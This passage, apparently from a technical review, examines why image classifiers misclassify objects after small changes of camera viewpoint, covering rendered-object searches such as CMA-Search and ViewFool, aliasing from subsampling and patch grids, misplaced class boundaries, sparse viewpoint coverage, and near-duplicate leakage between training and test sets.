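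The score is the overlap between the predicted and correct areas, averaged over the classes, with 1 as the maximum. In the hardest test, the memory contained only views at 0 degrees and the program had to label views from 15 to 90 degrees. DINOv3 scored 0.77, DINOv2 0.73 and CLIP 0.70. SigLIP2 and TIPS, two models trained on pictures with text, scored below 0.5.

Scores generally fell fastest over the smallest changes of angle and levelled off later. The early drop exaggerates the effect of angle because the score at 0 degrees is for views stored in the memory, so the first step changes both the angle and whether the view was stored.

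Lilova and colleagues also looked for sudden failures, which they defined as a loss of at least 10% of the starting score within one step. Only TIPS had one, at 30 degrees. The other six models declined gradually. But these scores are averages over many objects, and an average can decline gradually even if a model fails abruptly on each object, as long as it fails at different angles for different objects. Labelling pixels is also a different task from naming the object, since a model can place a toilet's outline slightly wrong and still identify it as a toilet.

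Vision-language models still have trouble with changes of camera position in more demanding tasks. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well they can judge how far a task has progressed when they compare a picture with a visual demonstration. Most did substantially worse when the picture and the demonstration came from different viewpoints, and the drop was especially large for small and medium-sized models. That test involves larger changes of view and more reasoning than object classification. There seem to be no published figures on how often the leading models of 2026 change an object's name between neighbouring views of a spin.

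## Evidence from rendered objects and searches for failing views

A graphics program can move its camera by a hundredth of a degree and change nothing else, whereas product turntables usually stop every 5 degrees and hovering drones drift. The program can also produce the training images, so researchers know the full range of views that a network learned from. They can't know this for a network trained on photographs from the web.

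Studies that use rendered images give up realism, and how much this matters depends on their design. Some researchers train and test a network on the same kind of renderings, so the training and test images match, but nobody would use that network. Others use renderings to test networks trained on photographs, so an error may come from the rendering instead of the viewpoint.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, took the second route, but first checked whether a network could recognize their renderings. They bought about 100 3D models, kept the best 30 and rendered each from 36 ordinary views. Google's Inception-v3 network classified 83% of these renderings correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet test photographs. Ruiz and colleagues tested ten networks on renderings from a simulated kitchen. The networks classified 81–87% of ImageNet pictures correctly but only 21–43%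 of the renderings, although many of these also show tiny or partly blocked objects.

### A training set with a known range of views

Madan and colleagues trained and tested on rendered images. They took 40 models in each of 11 categories from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models, and rendered 1,000 images of each model. The total is 440,000 images, which they round to half a million.

For each image, the program drew ten random numbers to set the camera: three for its position, three for the point it aims at, three for the direction that counts as up, and one for its field of view. The camera was between 0.5 and 8 units from the centre, in any direction, with a field of view between 35 and 100 degrees. "Up" could be any direction, so many objects appear tilted or upside down. One to four lamps of random position, size and colour lit each scene. Every object had the same plain material,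 so a network couldn't tell cars from chairs by their surfaces.

The test images came from the same ranges as the training images, so an upside-down car is not an unusual pose for these networks, though it would be for networks trained on photographs. If they still fail on it, a bias in the training views can't be the reason.

Training views can be sparse even when their range is known. A grid with just two values for each of the ten camera parameters would need $2^{10}$, or 1,024, images per object, not counting changes to the lamps. A test view can lie well inside the range and still be far from every training view of its object.

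The range also includes views that would be hard for anyone. From 8 units away with the widest field of view, an object one unit wide spans 5% of the image's width, or about 12 pixels in a 224-pixel image. From half a unit away with the narrowest field of view, only about a third of the object's width fits in the frame.

### How CMA-Search works

CMA-Search takes its name from covariance matrix adaptation, a method from the 1990s for minimising a function without computing its gradient. Madan and colleagues use it to minimise the network's score for the correct class:

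1. Start from an image that the network classifies correctly, and make its ten camera parameters the centre of the search.
2. Draw several new sets of parameters from a bell-shaped distribution around the centre, and render an image for each.
3. If the network misclassifies one of these images, stop.
4. Otherwise, rank the images by the score of the correct class, lowest first.
5. Move the centre towards the lowest-scoring images, and stretch the distribution in the directions that lowered the score.
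6. Return to step 2, for at most 15 rounds.

If the score for "car" falls from 0.9 to 0.7 when the camera moves down and zooms out, but rises when it moves left, the next round concentrates on low, wide views. The method needs only the network's scores, so it works with any classifier. Madan and colleagues also tried following the gradient through a differentiable renderer, but they had trouble finding errors this way, which they attributed to the small number of parameters.

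The search stops at the first error it finds, so a closer one may exist. Because it also changes all ten parameters at once, the published change in camera position accounts for only part of the change in the picture.

### Attack rates beside ordinary error rates

For ResNet18, a small convolutional network, CMA-Search found an error near 71% of the correctly classified images. The camera's position had changed by 1.83% on average. When the search could change only the lamps, it succeeded for 42% of the images, with an average change of 6.52%. (An earlier version of the paper put the lighting figure at 33%.)

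Madan and colleagues conclude that such failures are widespread, but these networks are not very accurate even without an attack, and their attack rates mostly follow their error rates. The table gives accuracy on new views of the objects used in training, and its last column is calculated from that accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy | Attack rate | Chance of an error among five random views |
|---|---|---|---|
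| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 63% |
| Truly Shift Invariant network | 80% | 53% | 67% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 76% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 89% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 90% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 93% |

The last three are vision transformers. The first two are convolutional networks with changes meant to keep their answers steady when the picture shifts.

ResNet18 misclassifies a quarter of all new views. Madan and colleagues found these errors throughout the range of camera positions, aims, tilts and fields of view, with no clear pattern separating them from the correct answers. A search should therefore often find an error. If errors were independent, five views drawn at random from the whole range would include at least one error with probability $1-0.75^5$, or 76%, which is higher than the attack rate.

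CMA-Search examined many more than five images. A search over ten parameters usually makes ten proposals per round, which would produce 150 images in 15 rounds.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Madan and colleagues. Errors are not independent, because some objects are harder than others, and a search that starts from correctly classified images starts more often with the easy ones. The search also stays close to a view the network classified correctly, where errors should be rarer than average. The attack rate therefore adds some information to the error rate, but little without the distance between the correct and failing views.

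Unfamiliarity with the objects can't explain the errors, since the networks had trained on 1,000 other views of each one. On 3D models outside the training set, ResNet18 was 70% accurate and the anti-aliased network 74%, while the transformers did about as well as before.

Madan and colleagues' search doesn't always find an error. When they tested simple shifts of the picture for comparison with camera movements, they found no errors near almost 95% of the images for the shift-invariant networks. However, a shift has only two parameters, while the camera has ten, so a search over camera movements has many more ways to find an error.

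More accurate networks would make a much better test. If a network classified 99% of random views correctly, five draws would include an error about 5% of the time, so an attack rate of 70% would be remarkable. Madan and colleagues report rates near 100% for networks with over 99% accuracy, but those networks classify artificial lists of numbers rather than pictures.

### The missing random search

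*Adversarial examples within the training distribution* does not compare its search with a random-search baseline, which would sample the same number of views within the same distance of each starting image and count how often it found an error.

If random draws succeeded nearly as often as CMA-Search, ordinary camera movements would also reach failing views regularly. If random draws rarely succeeded, the failing views would occupy small regions of viewpoints that a camera seldom passes through. An attack rate of 71% is compatible with either case. As a rough guide, suppose that each of 150 nearby views has an independent 0.8% chance of being misclassified. About 70% of the searches would then find an error, although conditional accuracy would be 99.2%, higher than the roughly 97% that Gu and colleagues measured in YouTube clips.

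Alcorn and colleagues compared random search with a search that followed estimated gradients, on the harder task of getting Inception-v3 to give one particular wrong label. For the typical combination of object and label, random search succeeded in 78% of trials and the gradient-based search in 92%. They allowed objects to take any pose, though, so this comparison can't show how well random search would do among nearby views.

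### Converting the camera change into degrees

A change of 1.83% is hard to convert to degrees because Madan and colleagues divide the change by the range of the camera parameters without giving that range. It could be 7.5 units, for the camera's distance from the centre, or 16, for each of its three coordinates. The percentage could also be an average over the coordinates, in which case all three may have changed by that much.

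The angle also depends on the camera's distance from the object. Moving the camera sideways by $d$ units at a distance of $r$ units changes the viewing direction by $\arctan(d/r)$.

| Distance from the object | 1.83% of 7.5 units (0.14) | 1.83% of 16 units (0.29) | 1.83% of 16 units in all three coordinates (0.51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 1.0° | 2.1° | 3.6° |
| 4.25 units (the average) | 1.8° | 3.9° | 6.8° |
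| 1 unit | 7.8° | 16° | 27° |
| 0.5 units | 15° | 30° | 45° |

At the average distance, the viewing direction changes by between about 2 and 7 degrees, similar to one step of a product turntable. From very close up, the change could be as large as 45 degrees. If the camera moves towards the object instead, the direction stays the same and the object's apparent size changes. Moving 0.29 units closer reduces the distance by 4% from 8 units away, but by 59% from half a unit away.

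In the earlier version of the paper, the change in position for the same 71% is less than 3.6%, about twice 1.83%. The team may have first divided by 8 and later by 16, or 3.6% may have been an upper limit and 1.83% an average. The earlier version also reports that the point the camera aims at changed by up to 11.6%, which moves the object to a different part of the frame.

So the experiment makes it likely that these networks fail within a few degrees of many views they classify correctly. It doesn't give an error rate per degree, and some of the failures may involve much larger turns.

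### Photographs with an artificial second view

ImageNet has only one photograph of most of its objects, so a search has to generate the neighbouring views. Madan and colleagues used a program that divides a photograph into layers at different depths and slides them against each other to imitate a small camera movement. The program can move the camera in three directions, but it can't turn or tilt the camera, zoom, or change the light. With these artificial views, CMA-Search found failures for both ResNet18 and CLIP.

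The program has to infer what was hidden behind foreground objects, and it sometimes produces a blurred picture. Madan and colleagues left out the blurred pictures, but they acknowledge that they can't be sure the rest are in-distribution. Fainter flaws could still affect the result, and a search for failures will tend to select pictures with those flaws because it favors whatever lowers the score.

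In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) measured how much viewpoint can affect image classification. For each of 100 detailed 3D models, they trained a neural radiance field, a network that learns an object's shape and colours from about 100 pictures and can then render it from new positions. They searched these renderings for viewpoints at which ResNet-50 failed, then rendered the original 3D models from the same viewpoints.

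When the camera could shift but not rotate, ResNet-50 misclassified 67% of the pictures from the radiance fields and 46% of those from the original models, nearly a third fewer. When the camera could also rotate, the rates were 98% and 91%, so the flaws in the radiance fields mattered much less.

Madan and colleagues' layer program can only make shifts. The loss of a third may not apply to it because it is a different program, but their CLIP examples need the same kind of check before they count as failures caused by viewpoint. The published version of the study, *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), keeps the figures of 71% and 42% and reports that the findings extend to CO3D. Such a check should be possible with CO3D because its hand-held videos contain real photographs from neighbouring positions.

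### Searches over all poses

Alcorn and colleagues placed their 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, at random angles and distances, and Inception-v3 classified a median of 3.09% of the poses correctly. This often-quoted figure is for unusual poses, since most random orientations of a fire engine never occur in ordinary photographs, and it was also far away in many of the pictures. AlexNet and ResNet-50 failed on more than 99% of a sample of poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, so these failures aren't specific to one network.

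One of Alcorn and colleagues' experiments concerns small changes. For each object, they took 100 poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, changed one parameter at a time to 100 random values, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error.

| Parameter | Share of random values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.3° |
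| Pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 81% | 9.2° |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% change in the object's area |

These angles are medians, although the paper's introduction presents them as the smallest that can cause an error. For a typical object, half of the starting poses had an error within about 8 to 10 degrees. Since 100 random angles are 3.6 degrees apart on average, the nearest error was probably a little closer than the table shows.

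These distances could arise without isolated failures among views that are otherwise classified correctly. If Inception-v3 recognised an object only within a continuous 36-degree range, a random starting point in that range would typically be 9 degrees from the nearer edge, which matches the table. Alcorn and colleagues' maps of the results also show correct answers confined to small regions. The experiment is good evidence that a modest turn often moves an object out of such a region, but weaker evidence about flicker in ordinary video, where most frames show the object in a familiar pose.

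Dong and colleagues also searched a wide range of views. Their camera could circle the object, roll up to 30 degrees either way and rise high above it. ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of random views in this range. The search looked for whole regions of failing views, and ResNet-50 misclassified 89–92% of the views in the regions the search found. The 54%, which Dong and colleagues label random search, is the average over 100 random views of each object. If they had counted only the worst of those 100, random search would probably have found a failing view of nearly every object.

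In Dong and colleagues' main setting, the failing positions around the object had a standard deviation of about 22 degrees. These regions are broad, so a camera that enters one may have to move a long way to leave it. Limiting the search to 45 degrees either way around the object, with smaller limits on the other two angles, lowered the success rate from 96% to 79%. Even this narrower range is far larger than the viewpoint change between nearby frames. The success rates also don't measure only changes from correct to incorrect answers, because ResNet-50 already misclassified 19% of the ordinary pictures used to train the radiance fields.

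The failures also occurred with real objects. Dong and colleagues photographed eight objects with a phone, including a shoe, a keyboard and a pineapple, searched for a viewpoint that would cause each to be misclassified, and filmed the object from around that position. For seven of the objects, ResNet-50 misclassified 81–100% of the video frames. It recognised the eighth, an orange, in every frame, probably because an orange looks the same from all sides.

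Dong and colleagues also published 10,000 of their rendered failing views as a test set called ImageNet-V. Most of the 40 classifiers they tried were right on 70–80% of ordinary views of the same objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V, from a large masked autoencoder, was 49.85%. Because the team chose the views to make ResNet-50 fail, the scores are lower than they would be on random views, and networks that resemble ResNet-50 are at a disadvantage. ImageNet-V is useful for comparing networks on difficult viewpoints, but it does not pair correctly classified views with neighbouring ones.

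### Sweeps at fixed steps

Testing every network on the same fixed series of camera or object positions avoids the bias of a search. For Counterfactual Simulation Testing, Ruiz and colleagues rendered 92 household objects under 27 kinds of lighting and changed one property at a time. They compared ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with Swin, a vision transformer, in five matched pairs.

The series that varies the camera's height has the finest steps, at 5 degrees, and its reference view is from 45 degrees above the horizontal. The networks lost many of their correct predictions when the camera was level with the object or directly above it. The best network, a large ConvNeXt, kept about 73% of its correct predictions from directly above. ConvNeXt usually kept more than Swin, and larger networks with more training data kept more than smaller ones.

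Most of these comparisons span large angles. The view from the top is 45 degrees from the reference, and only the views at 40 and 50 degrees are direct neighbours of the reference. Ruiz and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. A switch from "cup" to "vase" doesn't count as a failure if "cup" stays in the top five, so the results understate how often the label changes.

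Their curves for the camera circling the object in 30-degree steps are irregular, which they attribute partly to objects that become very hard to recognise within small ranges of angle. This suggests abrupt failures, but these steps are too coarse to locate them. The height series would be more suitable. Its 19 heights, 92 objects and 27 kinds of lighting should give about 47,000 pictures, enough to calculate worst-frame accuracy over neighbouring views.

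In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) rotated 17 objects through a full circle and tested 38 networks on them. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 points lower than for upright objects and was lowest at a rotation of 90 degrees. The most robust network was the EfficientNet-L2 trained with the Noisy Student method, which had also kept about 93% of its accuracy on the worst frames of ordinary videos.

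The networks did much better on real footage than on rendered objects. Their average accuracy on images from CO3D was 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same classes, and four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on CO3D as on the photographs. Abbas and Deny suggest that people who walk around an object with a phone don't capture all the unusual angles that a renderer can. A large loss of accuracy on rendered rotations is therefore weak evidence about how a network will do on ordinary footage.

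Judging by their image counts, Abbas and Deny rendered a view every 2 degrees, a finer spacing than in any of the photographed collections. They report only average accuracy at each angle. Like Lilova and colleagues' averages, these can hide abrupt failures on single objects. Counting changes in the predicted label between neighbouring images would reveal those failures without new renderings.

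## Explanations for failures near correctly classified views

Researchers have offered four explanations for why a classifier that is accurate on average can still fail close to a view it classifies correctly. Sampling steps inside the network can make its output depend on the object's exact position in the picture. The network may also have learned a slightly misplaced boundary between two classes, or its training set may contain too few pictures of some classes from some angles. The fourth explanation is that near-copies of test images in the training set can hide failures from developers, though they can't cause them.

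### Sampling inside the network

A small shift of an object can change a convolutional network's output because most networks subsample, which means they discard some filter responses to save computation, for example by keeping only every second one. Each filter slides across the whole picture, so when an object moves by one pixel, the filter's response moves by one pixel too. Many networks later average each filter's responses over all positions. This average wouldn't depend on where the object is if every response were kept, but subsampling can make it depend on the object's position.

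In a simplified version of an example by Azulay and Weiss, a filter detects part of an object at the fourth position in a row of six, or at the third if the picture has shifted by one pixel.

| Step | Original | Shifted | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter response | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Keep every second value, without blurring | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Instead, blur the response first (weights 1, 2, 1) | 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 4 and 4 |
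| Keep every second blurred value | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Subtract 1 and set negative values to zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 and 1 |

Without blurring, the part vanishes from one version and survives in the other. Blurring spreads the response over neighbouring positions, so both versions keep the same total. This follows from the sampling theorem, because samples capture a signal fully only if they are at least twice as frequent as its fastest oscillation, and blurring removes the fast oscillations.

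The last row shows why blurring isn't enough in a neural network. After filtering, a network typically adds or subtracts a constant and sets negative values to zero, which can make the two versions differ again.

Repeated subsampling makes the problem worse. Azulay and Weiss calculate that the network InceptionResNetV2 keeps one position in 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave its features unchanged.

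Vision transformers have a similar weakness because they cut the picture into patches that don't overlap, often 16 pixels wide. Shifting the picture by one pixel changes what every patch contains, whereas shifting it by 16 moves whole patches. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the patch grid as a distinct source of aliasing, which means errors caused by sampling too coarsely. In Shifman and Weiss's plots, DINOv2's score for the correct class rises and falls as the picture slides sideways, and they attribute this to the patches.

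If subsampling causes the failures, they should occur even when the image only shifts, become more frequent in deeper layers, and disappear in a network without subsampling. Azulay and Weiss found all three. They moved a crop of a photograph by one pixel, which changed the top-1 label in 5–14% of cases for three common convolutional networks. When they shrank the photograph and placed it on a black background, the rate was 11–29%. In simple classifiers trained on the features of intermediate layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones. They also trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images. It was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate (80%) as a similar network with subsampling, but such a network would require too much computation for larger images.

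*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) supports the same mechanism in transformers. It compares a small vision transformer with a version redesigned to avoid aliasing. Their accuracy on ImageNet is almost equal, at 70.4% and 70.5%, but the share of images that keep their predicted label after a random shift rises from 83.7% to 99.2%. For shifts that include half pixels, it rises from 82.0% to 98.7%. Half pixels matter because a real camera rarely moves a picture by a whole number of pixels. Another design in the comparison keeps the label for 100% of images after whole-pixel shifts but only 87.5% after half-pixel shifts.

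### What remains after the sampling is fixed

Those tests use cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. Cameras don't do this, so Shifman and Weiss tested realistic shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows how often at least one shift of the given size changed the label.

| Network | One-pixel shifts | Nine-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 14.6% | 34.8% |
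| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.2% | 24.8% |
| DINOv2 | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| AFC | 2.7% | 12.3% |

Shifman and Weiss's abstract gives a much higher figure, about 40%, for changes in features rather than labels. After the worst one-pixel shift, the closest match among 1,300 pictures of the same class changed for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP.

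AFC is a version of ConvNeXt-T whose design guarantees the same label after any cyclic shift. One-pixel shifts changed the label of about a quarter as many images with AFC as with ConvNeXt-T, and nine-pixel shifts changed half as many. If the two networks are otherwise comparable, aliasing accounts for most of ConvNeXt-T's label changes under one-pixel shifts and about half under nine-pixel shifts.

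AFC's remaining label changes must come from the strips that enter and leave at the edges of the picture. A diagonal one-pixel shift replaces only 447 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.9%. If replacing so few pixels changes a picture's label, the picture was probably already close to being labeled differently.

Azulay and Weiss extend their argument to pictures whose parts shift by different amounts, as a mug and the wall behind it do when the camera moves sideways. With proper sampling, a filter's average response stays the same as long as each region the filter covers moves as one piece. Regions along the mug's outline don't, so some failures would remain even with perfect sampling.

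Madan and colleagues' results on rendered objects fit this prediction. For the two networks designed to resist shifts, about half of the correctly classified images still had errors nearby that the search could find. When the search could move only the lamps, it found errors near 40% and 25% of these images, compared with 42% for an ordinary ResNet18. Moving a lamp changes shadows and shading but does not move the object's outline, so sampling is unlikely to explain many of these errors.

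Sampling is the best-supported explanation for label changes after pure shifts, but the share of failures it causes in ordinary video is unknown. The correlation of 0.97 between robustness to shifts and robustness to video isn't enough to determine this, since differences in accuracy probably inflate it.

### Class boundaries in high-dimensional data

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each class. If a learned boundary is slightly off, the classifier misclassifies the inputs between it and the true boundary. Theorists have proved for some simple kinds of data that most inputs lie close to a true boundary when the inputs have many dimensions. Even a small misplacement can then put errors near most of the correctly classified inputs.

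For example, suppose that every member of a class is a list of $N$ numbers, each between −10 and 10. A list is near the edge of the class if any of its numbers is near −10 or 10, and a longer list is more likely to contain such a number. For a random list, the average distance to the nearest edge is $10/(N+1)$, which is 0.48 for 20 numbers, 0.10 for 100 and 0.02 for 500.

Madan and colleagues used this class and a second one whose numbers all lie between 20 and 40. The task is trivial because any single number in a list is enough to determine the list's class. They trained five-layer networks on lists of 20, 100 and 500 numbers and kept those with over 99% accuracy on new lists. Starting from 1,000 correctly classified lists, they used CMA-Search to look for misclassified lists within the same class's range.

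The attack rate was close to 100% until the training set became very large. Networks for lists of 100 numbers needed almost 100 times as much training data to become robust as networks for lists of 20 numbers. For lists of 500 numbers, even 10 million training lists were not enough. Adding 20,000 of the misclassified lists to a training set of 100,000 lists of 100 numbers left the attack rate at 100%.

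A classifier can make such errors even if its accuracy is nearly perfect. Suppose a simple classifier adds up 75 of 100 numbers, subtracts the other 25 and chooses the higher class if the result is above 750. Random lists from the lower class give results around 0, with a standard deviation of 58, and those from the higher class give results around 1,500, so a random test would practically never reveal an error. But a list with 10 in the 75 added positions and −10 in the other 25 belongs to the lower class, and the classifier puts it in the higher class because its result is 1,000.

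In this example, the nearest error is about 82 units from a typical list, which is also the typical distance between two random lists of the class. An attack rate of 100% therefore doesn't show that the errors are close, especially since Madan and colleagues let the search run for up to 1,500 rounds. The distance to the errors is more informative, and it grew with the size of the training set until the nearest errors lay outside the class's range and no longer counted.

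### The role of the starting weights

Even with large training sets, only some networks were robust. To find out why, Madan and colleagues took one robust network, trained on 100,000 lists of 20 numbers, and varied one source of randomness at a time.

| What varied | Average attack rate |
|---|---|
| The random draws of the search | 14% |
| The order of the training examples | 22% |
| The training lists themselves | 8% |
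| The network's starting weights | 99% |

They conclude that robustness depends strongly on the starting weights, the random values a network has before training. The table supports this for the network they chose, but they chose it because it was robust. If most starting weights lead to fragile networks, drawing new ones will usually produce a fragile network. The experiment shows that favourable starting weights exist and still work with new training data. It doesn't show what makes them favourable, or whether they matter as much for networks that classify photographs.

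### Spikes or a misplaced boundary

Errors near correctly classified views could have two explanations. The learned function may have narrow spikes that scatter small pockets of wrong answers throughout a class's range. Training methods that penalise abrupt changes should smooth out these spikes. Alternatively, the function may be smooth but switch classes in the wrong place because few or no training examples lie near the true boundary. All errors would then lie next to that boundary, and smoothing would not help.

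Madan and colleagues distinguished between the two with church-window plots, which map a flat slice through the data. One axis runs from a correctly classified list to the misclassified list that the search found. The other runs in a random direction at right angles to it. Each point is white if the network classifies that list correctly, red if it classifies it wrongly, and black if the list lies outside the class's range.

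In every plot they made, white gave way to a single connected red area, with black beyond it. They take this as strong evidence for a misplaced boundary. But a flat slice shows only two of at least 20 dimensions, and it can miss spikes narrower than the spacing between its points. CMA-Search also moves towards lower scores for the correct class, so it is more likely to find a broad slope than an isolated spike.

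For artificial data, a program can colour the map by checking whether every number is between −10 and 10. Nobody can write such a rule for the set of all pictures of cars. Camera settings don't provide one either, because the true label stays "car" wherever the camera moves. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make these plots for images because the boundary between two object categories is hard to define.

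They nevertheless count the failures on rendered objects as support for the boundary theory. Those failures are equally compatible with spikes, and the networks also misclassified 18–42% of random views, whereas the networks in the artificial experiment were nearly perfect. The theory may still apply to images. At an accidental viewpoint, for example, pictures of two classes can be nearly identical, so a true boundary must be nearby. So far, though, almost all the evidence for the theory comes from lists of numbers rather than images.

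### Thin coverage of classes and viewpoints

A training set can contain plenty of buses and plenty of side views but few buses seen from the side. A network trained on it may recognise a bus from the front but misclassify it as the camera moves round to the side. If this explanation is right, failures should be rare among views that resemble the training images and common among views that don't.

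Azulay and Weiss tested this prediction for one-pixel shifts. They measured how typical each test image was by its similarity to the ten closest ImageNet training images. The label almost never changed for the most typical images, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. The average change in score followed the same pattern, so near-ties between classes can't fully explain the pattern.

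ImageNet's photographers favoured certain arrangements. Nearly all of its pictures of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. Random cropping during training makes a picture and its one-pixel shift equally likely to appear, but this teaches the network to ignore shifts only in pictures like those it was trained on. Anti-aliased networks, which blur before subsampling, were also less stable on less typical images, and their labels still changed up to 20% of the time on the least typical ones.

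Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested larger changes of angle more directly in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*. They arranged photographs of toy vehicles from iLab-2M in a grid of six categories by six horizontal viewing angles. They set aside six of the 36 combinations for testing, one in each row and column, so every category and every angle still appeared in training. They trained networks on increasing numbers of the other 30 combinations while keeping the total at 70,000 images, so the number of images per combination fell from about 3,900 with 18 combinations to about 2,300 with all 30.

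Training on more combinations of category and viewpoint made the networks more accurate on unseen combinations and slightly less accurate on new images of familiar ones. The same happened with rendered cars, handwritten digits of different sizes, and digits in different positions. The main score combines accuracy at naming the category with accuracy at naming the viewpoint, and neither accuracy rose consistently on its own. The results are therefore weaker evidence about object recognition alone than the combined score suggests.

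One objection is that a larger set of combinations is more likely to include angles close to the missing ones. To test this, the team started with the combinations closest in angle to the missing ones and then added more distant ones. The score on unseen combinations still rose, so variety helps even when the added angles are far away.

The team also looked for a mechanism in the last convolutional layer. They scored each unit, or neuron, for selectivity $S$ (how much more strongly it responds to its preferred category than to others) and invariance $I$ (how little that response depends on viewpoint):

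$$S=\frac{\hat a-\bar a}{\hat a+\bar a},\qquad I=1-(a_{\max}-a_{\min}),\qquad \Gamma=\sqrt{S\,I}$$

Here $\hat a$ and $\bar a$ are the neuron's average responses to its preferred category and to the others, and $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its strongest and weakest responses to the preferred category across viewpoints. Suppose a neuron responds to buses with 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 from six angles, and to other vehicles with 0.2 on average. Then $S$ is 0.5, $I$ is 0.4 and the combined score $\Gamma$ is 0.45. The typical combined score and performance on unseen combinations both rose with the number of combinations in training. This fits the idea that varied training produces neurons that respond to buses from any side, though a correlation can't show that such neurons cause the improvement.

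Neighbouring viewpoint groups in the rendered-car test were 18 degrees wide, far more than a camera usually moves between two video frames. Poor coverage of groups this wide can create a region of views that the classifier gets wrong, but a frame near a correctly classified one fails only if the camera crosses into that region.

In the 2021 experiments with rendered objects, classifiers failed even though the training views covered the whole range of angles evenly, so systematically missing angles cannot be the only cause of failures. Thin coverage could still be a cause, because the views were sparse and the artificial data suggest that the number of examples needed grows very fast with the number of dimensions.

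### Near-copies of test images in the training set

Some high accuracies come from tests that are too easy. A frame-level split can put nearly identical frames from one video in both the training and test sets, so a network can classify a test frame correctly by memorizing its near-copy. The network then makes few test errors, although it may fail on new objects or viewpoints.

*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-centre hardware, gives a formula for the extent of the problem. A program first puts near-duplicates in the same group. If $\mathcal S$ is the test set, $g(x)$ is the group of image $x$, and $G_{\mathcal T}$ contains all groups with an image in the training set, the leakage rate is

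$$L=\frac{|\{x\in\mathcal S: g(x)\in G_{\mathcal T}\}|}{|\mathcal S|}$$

When these images are split randomly, 75% of test images have a near-duplicate in the training set. Assigning each group of images entirely to either the training set or the test set reduces this rate to zero.

Several studies have scored the same method under both an easier and a stricter split. For *A Large-Scale Hierarchical Multi-View RGB-D Object Dataset*, Lai, Bo and colleagues filmed 300 household objects on a turntable from three heights and trained classifiers to identify individual objects. For *A View Independent Classification Framework for Yoga Postures* (2022), Chasmai, Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded 51 people with four cameras and classified their poses from the positions of points on the body. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) is about detecting wheat heads in field photographs.

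| Study | Easier split | Score | Stricter split | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, visual features | Other parts of the videos in training | 91.0 | One camera height held out | 60.7 |
| Lai and colleagues, visual and depth features | Other parts of the videos in training | 90.6 | One camera height held out | 74.8 |
| Chasmai and colleagues, own videos | Random frames | 99.7 | People held out | 98.0 |
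| Chasmai and colleagues, own videos | Random frames | 99.7 | One camera held out | 81.1 |
| Chasmai and colleagues, another team's videos | Random frames | 99.3 | People held out | 95.1 |
| *Beyond the Performance Illusion* | Random images | 80.0 | Similar images kept together | 70.0 |

The scores are accuracy for the turntable objects, F1 (which combines missed cases and false alarms) for yoga, and mean average precision for wheat.

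The yoga study comes closest to comparing a frame-level with an object-level split, with people in place of objects. Holding out people lowered the score by only 1.7 points on one collection and 4.2 on the other, but made the shortfall from a perfect score about seven times as large on both. Chasmai and colleagues estimate that about 3.5% of the frames in the second collection are mislabeled because the person was still moving into the pose. A score above 96.5% on that collection is therefore suspicious. To score 99.3% with the frame-level split, the classifier must have reproduced many of the wrong labels, which it could do only by remembering frames from the same video.

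Holding out a camera had a much larger effect than holding out people. The score on the held-out camera was 81.1 with three cameras in training, 75.8 with two and 65.9 with one. Thin coverage of viewpoints could explain this decline, but training on fewer cameras also meant training on fewer frames. The drops may also differ in size for image classifiers, because the task here was recognizing poses from body points, not naming objects in pictures.

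Lai and colleagues' 2011 results use hand-designed features, not a neural network. For the held-out height split, they trained on videos from 30 and 60 degrees above the horizon and tested on videos from 45 degrees. With visual features alone, this 15-degree difference cut accuracy by 30 points. Later researchers often used this split. Both of Lai and colleagues' splits include every test object in training, so they don't measure recognition of new objects. *Convolutional Models for Joint Object Categorization and Pose Estimation* (2015) therefore adds a split with unseen objects.

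The wheat results show that the choice of split can change a detector's validation score far more than its test performance. The detector trained with a random split scored 80.0 on the validation images but 61.5 on a separate test set. The detector trained with a stricter split, which kept similar images on the same side, scored 70.0 and 62.5. The random split therefore overstated test performance by 18.5 points, compared with 7.5 for the stricter split.

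As a precaution, many developers now keep related images in the same subset. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) does this with wildlife camera images because one passing animal triggers a burst of almost identical frames. *Selective Spatio-Temporal Fruit Inspector (S²FI)* (2026) assigns all videos of the same rotating fruit to one subset.

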